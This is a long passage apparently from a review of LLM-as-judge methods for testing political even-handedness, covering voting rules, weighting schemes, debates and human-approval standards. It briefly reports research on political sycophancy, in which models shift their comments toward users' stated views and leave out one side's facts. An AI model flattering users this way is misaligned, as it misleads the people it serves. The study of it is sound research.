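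The panel cost $1.25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.25 per million of output, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, seven to eight times as much. The panel was cheaper because it used small models, so a tester who wants three of the strongest models would lose that saving. The judges in the main task were also given the correct answer, which judges of political slant don't have.

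Newer models' biases also partly cancel when their ratings are averaged. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten current models rate how positive or how toxic about 500 sentences were, and compared the ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence. Each model tended to rate too high or too low, and its tendency was similar on both tasks. Averaging the ratings of three different models, whose prompts and rating scales could also differ, reduced the average bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. Both figures are fairly close to the 42% expected of independent judges. When all three models used the same prompt and scale, the bias fell by only 27.9% and 18.6%. Most of the gain came from adding a second judge, and judges beyond the third added little.

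The average biases of these single judges were already small, at 0.07 and 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, and the panel removed a large share of that error. The result still suggests that varying the prompt wording between judges, as well as the model, would be an easy way to improve political tests. Every judge has to use the same definition of fairness, or they will be voting on different questions.

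### Panels for political questions

Researchers have tried several ways of making a panel fair on political questions. For *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) chose judges with different politics. Their test puts a model through 20 role-played dilemmas, such as a union drive at work, with rising pressure to take a side. The judges score how strongly each reply shows ten values, five that the researchers class as liberal and five as conservative. The combined scale runs from −100 (fully right) to +100 (fully left). Based on early results from the same test, they chose the rightmost model (Grok-4.1), the leftmost (GPT-4.1-mini) and one near the middle (Claude-3.7-Sonnet) as judges, and averaged their scores.

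The three judges agreed closely, with weighted kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. They also scored three control answers whose slant was known. The left-leaning answer scored +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. The balanced answer should have scored near zero. Perhaps it leaned left without its writers noticing, or perhaps the judges score balanced answers as mildly left-wing.

This affects the main result, in which seven of eight models leaned left, with average scores from about 25 to 39, and Grok scored −8. If +15.5 is the true centre, Claude's 25 becomes 9 and Grok's −8 becomes −23. The order of the models stays the same, but Grok moves from roughly neutral to about as far right of centre as the leftmost model is left of it. One control answer isn't enough to establish where the centre is. Collecting a few dozen balanced answers by writers from both parties would be an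 inexpensive way to find out.

The control also casts doubt on how the panel was chosen. Scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6, so judges from opposite ends of the test seem to have scored it almost the same. Choosing judges by their slant when they play a role doesn't guarantee that their slants will cancel out when they grade. Choosing them by how they score control answers would be more direct. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that their choice rests on their own results and that Claude was both judge and test subject. GPT and Grok models were also among the eight tested.

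*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Thirteen models commented on short news items about policy, first with no information about the user, and then with a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, or both. Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers averaged the three scores. They reported how far each model moved from its own starting point, to try to avoid the question of where the centre is.

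A constant judge bias cancels out in such a difference. If a judge reads every comment two points too far left, it will score a model at −3 instead of −1 before the user says anything and at +2 instead of +4 afterwards, but the shift is still 5 points. Fu and colleagues assume that judge bias is roughly stable across conditions, and the shifts are only as reliable as that assumption. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment left out one side's facts, they used a majority vote instead. By that measure, the share of comments that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28% when the user stated an opinion.

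Shifts are harder to measure reliably than starting positions. Any two of the judges ranked the starting positions almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.91, but when the user gave both an identity and an opinion, the correlations for the shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. This is to be expected because subtracting one score from another removes the large, obvious differences between comments, on which judges easily agree, and keeps the errors from both scores. On 100 of these comments, the panel's average had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, and the researchers advise caution about exact sizes and rankings in that condition. Two of the three judges were also among the thirteen graded models, so each of those two cast one of the three votes on its own comments.

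In *Relative Bias*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each score answers from eight other models or chatbots, from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (censorship or disinformation). The researchers kept the judges' scores separate and tested whether one model's average differed from the average of the others by more than the others normally differ among themselves.

| Graded model and topic | Gemini's score (average of the others) | GPT-4o's score (average of the others) |
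|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 on China | 7.0 (2.6) | 7.1 (2.2) |
| DeepSeek R1 on the United States | 2.5 (2.5) | 2.0 (1.8) |
| Meta AI chatbot on Meta | 5.2 (3.1) | 4.2 (2.3) |

Both judges reached the same conclusions. DeepSeek R1 stood out on 100 sensitive questions about China but not on 100 about the United States. Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta. DeepSeek R1 didn't stand out on the China questions when it ran on Amazon's servers, and the open version of Llama 4 didn't stand out on the questions about Meta, so the cause seems to lie in how the companies run their own services. A third method, which used no judge and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, led to the same conclusions.

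Keeping the judges' scores separate was a good choice. GPT-4o scored more leniently than Gemini in most of these comparisons, which an average would have hidden, and the findings held under both judges. But gaps of four or five points on a ten-point scale are easy to see, and most political differences between Western models are much smaller. The rubric mainly covers evasion and official propaganda, so it could easily miss a partisan slant in a frank answer. Comparing models also misses any bias they all share, and most of the comparison models were Western.

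### Four ways to combine the same votes

The rule for combining votes can change the result even when the votes stay the same. In this invented example, three judges compare models X, Y and Z in pairs to decide which gives more balanced answers. Each number is the probability a judge assigns to the first model in the pair being more balanced.

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
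| Judge 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Judge 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Judge 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

Under majority vote, X beats Y two to one, Y beats Z two to one, and X beats Z unanimously, so the ranking is X, Y, Z. The rule is simple and limits the influence of any one extreme judge. But it doesn't account for confidence, so Judge 2's very slight preference counts as much as Judge 3's strong one.

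The mean uses that confidence, but here it produces a cycle instead of a ranking: Y narrowly beats X, Z narrowly beats Y, and X easily beats Z. Judge 3 causes this, because its own verdicts form the same cycle. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the means restores the order X, Y, Z, but the three models come out much closer together than Judge 1 would put them.

A minority veto lets a small number of judges block a result. When models are compared, the rule can let a single judge block the claim that one is more balanced than another. In a pass-or-fail test, an answer fails if a set number of judges object, even if most approve. This suits a tester who thinks missing a biased answer is worse than flagging a fair one.

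The fourth rule, BT-sigma, gives more weight to judges whose verdicts fit together. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, add one number per judge, σ (sigma), to the Bradley-Terry model. If A and B have strengths a and b, then for judge k

P(judge k prefers A) = exp(a/σₖ) / (exp(a/σₖ) + exp(b/σₖ)).

A judge with a small σ reacts sharply to differences in strength, while a judge with a very large σ chooses almost at random. A computer searches for the strengths and σ values that together best explain all the comparisons, without human labels.

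No ranking can explain Judge 3's circular preferences in the table, so the best fit treats them as random and gives them no weight. Strengths of about 2.8 for X, 1.4 for Y and 0 for Z fit both Judge 1 and Judge 2, with σ equal to 1 for Judge 1 and about 7 for Judge 2. The panel's ranking is therefore X, Y, Z, and Judge 1 influences it most.

Qian and colleagues tried this with eight small open-weight judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The correlation between the panel's ranking and the human one, multiplied by 100, was 50.5 with BT-sigma, 49.4 with ordinary Bradley-Terry on the averaged probabilities, and 45.2 with simple averaging. Weighting the judges therefore gave a small gain. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 50.4 on its own, so the other seven judges added almost nothing, and without the weights they made the result slightly worse. But a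 tester without human ratings wouldn't have known that Gemma was the best, and the σ values tended to indicate which judges were better.

BT-sigma treats consistent judges as more reliable, but a consistent judge can still be biased. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, or the more left-wing one, will never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method would treat it as reliable. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the method wouldn't correct a bias shared by a consistent majority of judges. BT-sigma also needs the judges' underlying probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

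Human ratings can show which judges agree with people, which consistency alone can't. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which of ten judges would agree with human experts on a given text, based on features such as its length, vocabulary and topic. The program选 picks the judges it expects to be most reliable for that text and weights their scores by predicted reliability. On summaries and on answers drawn from source documents, this method matched human rankings better than single judges or fixed panels did. Panels of about five to eight judges worked best in two of the tasks. If the program were trained on ratings of political answers, it would learn the raters' political leanings.

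### When most judges make the same kind of mistake

Voting works badly when judges tend to err in the same direction. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had fourteen models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then had all fourteen judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, meaning it suggested something wrong or described code that wasn't there.

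Most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it also rejected about one valid item in six. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem because a judge that approved everything would be right more than 92% of the time.

A majority vote strengthens whatever most judges tend to do, which here is to approve. Suppose three judges each catch an invalid item 25% of the time, independently. At least two of them catch it only 16% of the time, so the panel catches fewer invalid items than any one judge. If one objection is enough to reject an item, the panel catches 58%, but it also raises more false alarms. If each judge wrongly rejects 4% of valid items, the panel with a one-vote veto rejects about 12%. With this veto, real judges catch fewer errors than the example suggests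 because they tend to miss the same items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives such dependence between votes as the reason its juries failed to improve reliability. In the study of fourteen judges, every judge missed the same 26% of the invalid items.

The full panel caught 19.2% of invalid feedback by majority vote and 30.9% when any four judges could veto. Jain and colleagues mostly report the error in the estimated share of a model's feedback that is valid. For the model with the largest error, the worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, majority vote by 14.8 and the veto by 2.8.

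AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary by the study's research group in Singapore, compares the last two figures directly, which makes the veto look better than it is. Almost 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and because the majority rule needed eight approvals, a missing verdict counted against the feedback. After the researchers repaired most of the gaps, the majority's largest error fell to 4.8 points. The veto's 2.8 also comes from the repaired data, so its advantage there is 2 points. The veto is also much less sensitive to missing verdicts, which is useful in practice. Its largest error on the unrepaired data was 4.4 points.

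The low error also doesn't mean the veto rejects the right items. Of 1,000 typical pieces of feedback, about 75 are invalid. At the reported rates, the veto rejects 23 of those and about 42 valid ones. The total, 65, is close to 75, so the estimated share of invalid feedback is nearly right, even though most of the rejected items were valid and the veto missed most of the invalid ones. A tester could use such a panel to estimate how often a model fails, but not to decide which answers failed.

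The number four wasn't known in advance either. The researchers chose it with the human labels, and a panel on another task would need its own labels to find its own threshold. Once a tester has such labels, there is a more direct method, which is to measure each judge's leniency and correct for it:

share approved = (share valid × approval rate for valid items) + (share invalid × approval rate for invalid items).

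If a judge approves 96% of valid and 75% of invalid items, a model whose feedback is 90% valid gets an approval rate of 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 93.9%. A tester who knows the judge's two rates can work back from 93.9% to 90%. With a judge this lenient, though, an error of one point in the approval rate changes the corrected figure by nearly five points. Jain and colleagues fitted the rates of all fourteen judges together. With human labels for five models, the largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points, but with no labels it was 15.8 points, much worse than simple voting on the repaired data.

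Some current judges err on the lenient side and others on the strict side. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. All ten models were accurate, but 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were wrong approvals, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Another Gemini model had written the answers, which may explain part of the leniency. Longer instructions made most judges stricter, and wrong approvals fell from 81% of all mistakes with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. A tester can choose judges that err in opposite directions, or make them stricter with a more detailed rubric. Either way, the tester first has to measure the direction of their errors, because overall accuracy doesn't show it.

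Tests of even-handedness resemble the feedback study in that most pairs pass. If the judges on a panel tend to let uneven pairs through, as GPT-5 sometimes did with Llama 4's polite non-answers, a majority vote will make the graded model look fairer than it is. Code feedback is easier to check than political writing, so the rates may not carry over, but a veto seems the better rule for choosing which pairs people should read. If people don't read those pairs, a judge that notices a one-sided omission is outvoted two to one, because the judges that missed it never see its reasons.

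## Panels of judges that discuss before they decide

Discussion lets judges share what they notice. Suppose one of three judges points out that an essay for a higher minimum wage cites four studies, while the essay against it cites none. The other two can check the essays and revise their verdicts. A critic can also expose a weak reason, for example by showing that a judge called an essay "thorough" only because it was long.

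Judges can also talk one another out of correct verdicts. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Exactly one judge is right in 9.6% of cases, and exactly one is wrong in 38.4%. Discussion therefore beats a majority vote only if a lone judge is more than four times as likely to persuade the others when it is right as when it is wrong. If the judges are right only 60% of the time, it needs to be only more than 1.5 times as likely. So discussion looks most promising on hard cases, provided that good reasons persuade models much better than bad ones do.

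### Judges that take turns

The best-known procedure comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*. In its standard form, two copies of the same model compare two answers:

1. Each judge receives the question, both answers and a description of its role, which gives it a particular outlook.
2. One judge writes its assessment.
3. The other reads that assessment and writes its own.
4. Both take another turn, with the conversation so far in front of them.
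5. The researchers collect the final verdicts and take the majority, or the average if the verdicts are scores.

The judges don't have to agree at the end. In two variants they write at the same time instead of in turn, and in one of these an extra model summarises each round for them.

Chan and colleagues tested panel discussion on 80 open-ended questions. The panel chose between two chatbots' replies to each question, and its choice counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three people. Discussion raised ChatGPT's accuracy as a judge from 53.8% to 60.0%, and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8%. ChatGPT got five more questions right and GPT-4 got two more, so the GPT-4 result could easily be due to chance. The three people each matched the majority on 69% to 76% of questions.

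Giving the judges different roles seems to matter more than letting them talk. When both ChatGPT judges had the same role description, their accuracy was 53.8%, the same as one judge alone, and extra turns of discussion didn't help either. A tester can give judges different roles without letting them talk, so these results support discussion less than they first appear to.

One of the published conversations also points to a risk for bias tests. Three judges discuss two lists of advice on stress. One prefers the more detailed list, another replies that a short list may suit some readers better, and they agree that the lists are equally good. People had also called them equal, so the panel was right. But a tie counts as a pass in a test of even-handedness, so a panel that tends to settle on "both have merit" would be too lenient.

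### Judges that assess verdicts

A meta-judge reads other judges' verdicts and reasons, not just the answers. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-judges to filter verdicts. A judge compares two answers and explains its choice. The meta-judges then score the explanation and the choice from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including accuracy, logic and fairness. The researchers keep the verdict only if its weighted score is above 4.5.

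The experiment directly compared voting with discussion on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions with known solutions. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the meta-judges.

| How the meta-judges worked | Share of kept verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| No filter | 61.7% |
| Separate scores, then a majority vote | 77.3% |
| Separate scores, then an average | 75.6% |
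| Discussion, then a majority vote | 72.6% |
| Discussion, then one summariser's score | 65.4% |

With only two meta-judges, a majority means both, so a verdict was kept only if it passed both. The rule was the same with and without discussion, and discussion lowered the result by almost five points while doubling the cost. With the summariser, a verdict had to pass only one score, a looser filter, so its poor result is harder to interpret. Li, Mohamud and colleagues suggest that the meta-judges' opinions converged during discussion, which removed disagreement that would have caught errors. A filter can also reach a high share by keeping very few verdicts, so a tester should check how many are kept.

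A meta-judge can also settle a case after reading several verdicts. In the "select" version, it adopts the best verdict. In the "conclude" version, it writes its own, which lets it combine sound points from different judges. Either way, it may repeat mistakes from the verdicts it reads, and the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists bias and the spread of errors among the method's limitations.

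### Advocates, a judge and a jury

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, borrow their procedure from a courtroom. It separates the models that argue from the models that decide. The cheaper of its two versions has one round:

1. Three advocates for each answer write short defences of it. Their instructions are to persuade, not to be impartial.
2. A model merges the three defences of each answer into one.
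3. A judge scores the two merged defences from 1 to 20 on six criteria, such as relevance, accuracy and clarity.
4. Five jurors read the record, which doesn't identify the advocates. Each juror has a persona: a retired ethics professor, a young environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker or a technology entrepreneur.
5. The jurors vote without seeing one another's votes. The majority wins, and the judge's scores break a tie.

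The longer version has one advocate per answer and up to five rounds. Before each new round, each advocate reads the opponent's last argument and the judge's feedback, then improves its case. The debate stops early if the gap between the judge's scores stabilizes or the budget runs out. 58% of debates stopped by the second round.

### MALIBU and the labelled authors

Mirza and colleagues used panels of AI judges to study social bias. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write two nearly identical responses to each of many scenarios, such as a fitness trainer guiding a client through exercise, diet and progress. They then told the judges who had supposedly written each response: someone female or male; Black, White, Asian or Hispanic; or Muslim, Jewish, Christian or atheist. The judges had their own personas and discussed the responses over several rounds, defending their scores and criticising one another's.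 The researchers ran the test once with GPT-4o mini as the judges and once with DeepSeek-V3.

In one phase, the judges scored a single response from 0 to 10 for creativity, accuracy, efficiency and reliability, with only its demographic label changing. Both models scored the response higher on all four qualities when it was labeled "female" than when it was labeled "male". GPT-4o mini gave its highest accuracy and reliability scores under the Hispanic and Black labels. DeepSeek-V3 gave its lowest scores overall under the atheist label, but its highest for creativity. Mirza and colleagues think the models may be overcorrecting for bias against women.

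In the other phase, the judges saw both responses under different labels, such as "Black" and "Asian", and picked the better one. GPT-4o mini's choices were close to even, with no group's win rate more than 6.25% from the mean. DeepSeek-V3 favoured some groups more strongly. Gender made the biggest difference for both models.

MALIBU measures the bias of the judges, not of the model that wrote the responses. The scoring phase does this fairly well because only the label changes. The differences are statistically significant, but with this many scores even a tiny difference can be, so significance is little help in deciding whether a tester should worry. The comparison phase is weaker because the two texts differ slightly, so one may be better. A win rate near 50% also doesn't prove neutrality, because a judge that always picked the first response would produce one too if the labels appeared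 in random order.

MALIBU uses only two judge models, both from 2024, which is too few to support a claim about AI judges in general. It also doesn't compare the results with those of the same judges working alone, so it can't show whether discussion increased or reduced their bias. Showing this would require testing the judges before and after they talk.

### What one round of debate does

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, ran such a test. They gave a judge two answers to score and then made an irrelevant change, as in the CALM tests. Their consistency rate, which is CALM's robustness rate under another name, is

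CR = (1/N) × Σ I(yᵢ = yᵢ′),

where N is the number of pairs, yᵢ is the verdict on pair i, yᵢ′ is the verdict after the change, and I is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A rate of 0.772 on 480 pairs means that about 371 verdicts survived. The researchers made four changes: swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one of them, claiming that most people preferred one, and asking the judge to reason through the task first.

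In the debate, a judge gives its scores and reasons, a critic responds with objections and scores of its own, and the judge keeps or revises its verdict. The judge's last verdict counts. The table shows how debating four different critics affected the order consistency of one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

| Critic | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
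| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| The same Qwen model | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |

Consistency fell for every pairing of judge and critic and for all four changes, by about 8 points on average. It did not recover in later rounds or fall much further. Strong judges also became less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.821 to 0.715 when it debated another copy of itself.

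Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But they encouraged the critic to reach a different verdict from the judge's, and they strengthened that instruction because smaller models weren't critical enough. Such a critic argues against the judge's verdict whether or not the verdict is right. If the judge sometimes switches in response, its verdicts become less stable even if it has no bias.

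A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and the critic changes the judge's verdict at random in one debate out of five. The chance that the verdict changes in exactly one of the two debates on a pair is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. A judge that started with a consistency of 0.772 would then end at 0.772 × 0.68 + 0.228 × 0.32 = 0.598, almost exactly the consistency measured with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic. Random changes could therefore explain the largest fall in the table without any extra bias towards either position. Separating bias from instability would require a control like CALM's, in which the same debate is run twice with nothing changed, and the main results don't include one.

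The instruction can't be the only cause, though, because the same judge barely changed when Llama was the critic. The researchers also tried a critic without position bias. This was an older Qwen model with PINE, a method that changes how a model processes the two answers so that their order can't affect its output. With this critic, GPT-4o mini's order consistency on the same 480 pairs rose from 0.793 alone to 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three. Llama 3.3 went from 0.814 to 0.821 after three rounds, but on a second dataset it stayed below its solo score, at 0.788 against 0.823. A critic whose arguments don't depend on the order can evidently make a judge more consistent, at least sometimes. But PINE only removes position bias, and nobody has a comparable method for removing a judge's political slant.

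Meta-judges, which read several verdicts and then select one or write their own, did better than debating judges. Their consistency was about 1.4 points below a single judge's on average, with no significant difference for order swaps. On the second dataset, GPT-4o mini's order consistency rose from 0.793 to 0.854 when it read four verdicts and wrote its own, and to 0.831 when it selected one of the four. Across all tests, writing a new verdict had an advantage of only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, although Ma and colleagues present it as the better method. Pool size made a clearer difference, with pools of two doing worse than pools of three or four.

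Adding the order-proof judge to the meta-judges' pool had little effect. Meta-judges that had to select a verdict chose that judge's verdict less often than they would have by chance, perhaps because newer models wrote more convincing explanations. This weakens the case for discussion, which depends on judges recognising the better reason.

### Strict judges pull the panel down

A debate that makes verdicts less consistent could still bring them closer to human judgments. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Consensus*, a separate work from Jain and colleagues' study of code feedback with the same title. Six models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the scores with human ratings.

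Their main debate had a strict judge and a lenient judge, both running on the same model. Each scored the text alone, then read the other's scores and reasons and revised its own over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores. The researchers also tried two neutral judges, the strict judge alone, the lenient judge alone, and a debate in which the judges saw each other's reasons but no numbers. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the human score that gives extra weight to large misses.

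| Arrangement | Error on essays | Error on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges, with discussion | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges, with discussion | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| The same, with numbers hidden | 1.040 | 0.994 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.884 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.498 |

The single judge's scores were closer to people's than those of any panel that discussed, and so was its ranking of the texts. Most of the panels' disadvantage came from assigning roles to the judges. Two neutral judges were about as accurate as one on the summaries, and on the essays Gemma 3 12B alone accounted for roughly three quarters of their extra error. The largest Qwen model in the study scored both summaries and essays more accurately after a neutral discussion than alone.

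When the strict and lenient judges discussed the essays, the lenient judge changed its scores more. Alone, the strict judge scored the essays 0.75 points below people and the lenient judge 0.09 above them. Averaging their scores would have put the panel 0.33 points too low, but after discussion it was 0.59 points too low. This may be because a specific fault is easier to point to in a text than a general strength.

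Hiding the scores made the results worse, so the judges weren't simply copying each other. Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. The two judges running on the largest Qwen model ended only 0.002 points apart on the essays, but their error of 1.281 was the highest of any model in the standard debate.

The lenient judge's low error is partly a result of generous human ratings. People gave the summaries 4.3 out of 5 on average, so a judge that scores generously will be close to them even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one. The lenient judge did rank texts slightly less well than the neutral one. The models were also small, from 4 to 27 billion parameters plus GPT-4o mini, and stronger models may defend their verdicts better. In a political test, a critic instructed to start by assuming the answers are biased will probably lower every model's even-handedness score, and the panel's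 agreement won't reveal this.

### When conformity passes a threshold

The convergence in these experiments has a mathematical explanation in Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, who adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Write A as +1 and B as −1, and let m be the average verdict of the panel. Leaving out random variation, the average in the next round is

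m′ = tanh((λz × m + b) / T),

where λ is how strongly each judge conforms, z is how many other judges it can see, b is its own lean, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

The outcome depends on whether λz/T is above or below 1. Suppose the judges have no lean of their own, and 55% of them start with A by chance, so the average m is 0.1. If λz/T is 0.5, m falls to 0.05 in the next round and 0.025 in the one after, and the accidental majority fades. If λz/T is 2, m rises to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and after five rounds 97% of the judges choose A. When the judges do share a small lean, the same process turns it into near-unanimity in that direction. In a panel of three to ten judges, the change in behavior around 1 is gradual.

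Okawa found this pattern in an experiment where six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared answers that the two models had written. At low temperatures, the judges' modest preference for their own model's answers became a consensus within one or two rounds, and the judges agreed less with people. At higher temperatures, the preference stayed weaker. This is awkward for testers, who often set the temperature to 0 to make results reproducible, as Chan and colleagues and Song, Kim and colleagues both did.

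The formula also means that adding judges reduces random error if they vote separately, but increases z, and with it the pressure to conform, if they read one another's verdicts. Letting each judge see only some of the others' verdicts reduces that pressure.

Mixing models also helps. In a task with no right answer, choosing between the symbols O and I, panels of three identical models ended with average choices from −0.7 to 0.5, while panels that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Models differ in how much they conform, so the members of a mixed panel don't all switch to the same choice at once. In the judging experiment, Okawa reduced self-preference and improved accuracy by mixing temperatures rather than models, so expecting mixed models to help a panel of AI judges is still an extrapolation from the simpler symbol task. The models in that task saw only one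 another's choices, without reasons, so it shows how models conform but not how well they respond to a good argument.

### Why D3 did better

Harrasse and colleagues report much better results. With GPT-4 Turbo in every role, a single judge agreed with people on 72.5% of MT-Bench comparisons, their version of ChatEval on 78.2%, D3's one-round version on 85.1% and its longer version on 86.3%. The gains were similar on two other benchmarks. Order consistency, which fell in Ma and colleagues' debates, rose from 81.7% with one juror to 94.8% with a full jury. The short version used about 3,050 tokens per comparison and the long one 4,650, against 850 for a single judge.

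The procedures differ in who argues and who decides.

| Study | Who argues | Who decides | Do the deciders see one another's verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Judges with different roles | The same judges | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues, debate | A judge, and a critic with instructions to disagree | The judge | It sees the critic's |
| Song, Kim and colleagues | A strict and a lenient judge | The same two, by average | Yes |
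| Harrasse and colleagues | Advocates for each answer | Five jurors, by majority | No |

D3 gives both answers the same number of defenders, so jurors face pressure from both sides, whereas Ma and colleagues' critic always argued against the judge's latest decision. D3's jurors also vote separately, so they can't follow one another, but they all read the same arguments and run on the same model.

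It is hard to tell how much the debate itself contributed. Harrasse and colleagues varied the jury and got these results on MT-Bench:

| Jury | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% |
| One juror, with a persona | 74.8% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% |
| Five jurors, with personas | 85.1% |

The researchers credit the larger jury with most of the gain. But one juror without a persona had a kappa of 0.45, the same as the single judge that read no debate. Either the debate didn't help that juror, or the researchers used the ordinary single judge for that row.

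The jurors' rate of agreement favours the second explanation. Any two of them gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time. If each verdict is A or B, that rate means the average juror is in the minority on at most 7% of comparisons, so a majority vote can't beat the average juror by more than 7 points. The reported gain from using five persona jurors instead of one is 10.3 points. If these figures come from comparable questions, voting can't explain all of the gain, and the debate may have supplied the rest. A test in which five persona jurors vote on the answers alone, with no advocates, would show whether it did.

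The personas brought a gain of 5.7 points on subjective tasks, such as writing and ethics, but only 0.5 points on coding and maths. That is encouraging for political tests, although the accuracy figures for both groups are around 81%, which doesn't fit the overall figure of 85.1% on the same questions. The results also depend on the base model. With Llama 3 70B in every role, D3 reached 73.9% on 100 questions, compared with 73.1% for ChatEval and 68.3% for a single judge, so its lead over ChatEval almost disappeared.

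Harrasse and colleagues also offer a proof that extra advocates widen the expected gap between a better and a worse answer when each answer is scored by its best defence. The proof assumes that defences of the better answer tend to score higher, but that isn't enough to guarantee a wider gap. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 10, and a defence of the worse one is equally likely to score 0 or 10. With one advocate each, the average gap is 5. With three each, the worse answer has more chances at a strong defence and scores 0 only one time in eight, so the average gap shrinks to 1.25.

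D3 would also need changes before anyone used it on mirrored prompts. It is designed to pick a winner, and in the longer version the judge is told to give feedback that leads to "more divergent scores in future rounds". Most mirrored pairs are even-handed, so that instruction could create differences where none exist. An advocate defending an essay for abortion rights may also end up defending abortion rights, and the jurors would then vote on the issue rather than on the quality of the help.

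A better arrangement would have one advocate argue that the pair is even-handed and another argue that it isn't. The jurors could vote before and after reading the arguments, still without seeing one another's votes. The first vote would give the tester an ordinary panel's verdict to fall back on. Comparing the two votes would identify the pairs on which the arguments changed the result, and those are the pairs most worth giving to people to read.

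## People on both sides of an issue as the standard

AI judges evaluate only the text, whether they work alone, vote or debate. They can count the arguments for each side, compare the evidence and detect a warning that appears on only one essay. Some researchers think these checks can never establish whether an answer is neutral, because neutrality depends on the people who disagree about the issue as well as on the text.

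When an answer on abortion uses the word "fetus", some readers see the ordinary medical term, while others think the word assumes one side's position. "Unborn child" causes the same disagreement in reverse. Nothing in the answer shows which term is neutral, so an AI judge that accepts "fetus" is either following a convention from its training or predicting how readers will react. People who reject the convention can fairly ask who chose it, and a prediction has to be checked by asking readers. That check is still needed when many AI judges agree with one another.

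Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist, makes a similar argument in *AI's Political Architecture*. He thinks contested political questions have no objectively correct answer to measure bias against. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust a company's model to grade the company's own products, even if it grades them accurately. Using a panel of models from rival companies partly addresses the second objection, but the people affected still have no say in the standard.

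AI judges are still useful under this standard. If a model writes a full essay for one side and a thin one for the other, hardly anyone on either side would say it helped both equally, and a judge can find such cases without a survey. But the judge has to guess whether a phrase is loaded, or whether an argument is the one its supporters would actually make.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) turns this idea into something testers can measure. An answer is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side say it fairly includes their view, and that percentage is as high as possible. Jonathan Stray, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, calls this maximum equal approval.

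Under maximum equal approval, an answer can persuade people as long as both sides find it fair. Stray rejects a simpler definition, that a neutral model never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train such a model by penalising any shift in how people intend to vote after talking to it. But the model would then have to hide good arguments, and perhaps lie, because it would be penalised for any fact that changed someone's mind.

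Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the definition formally. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁ and s₂ be the approval the answer gets from each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier where the two sides are closest:

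y* = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

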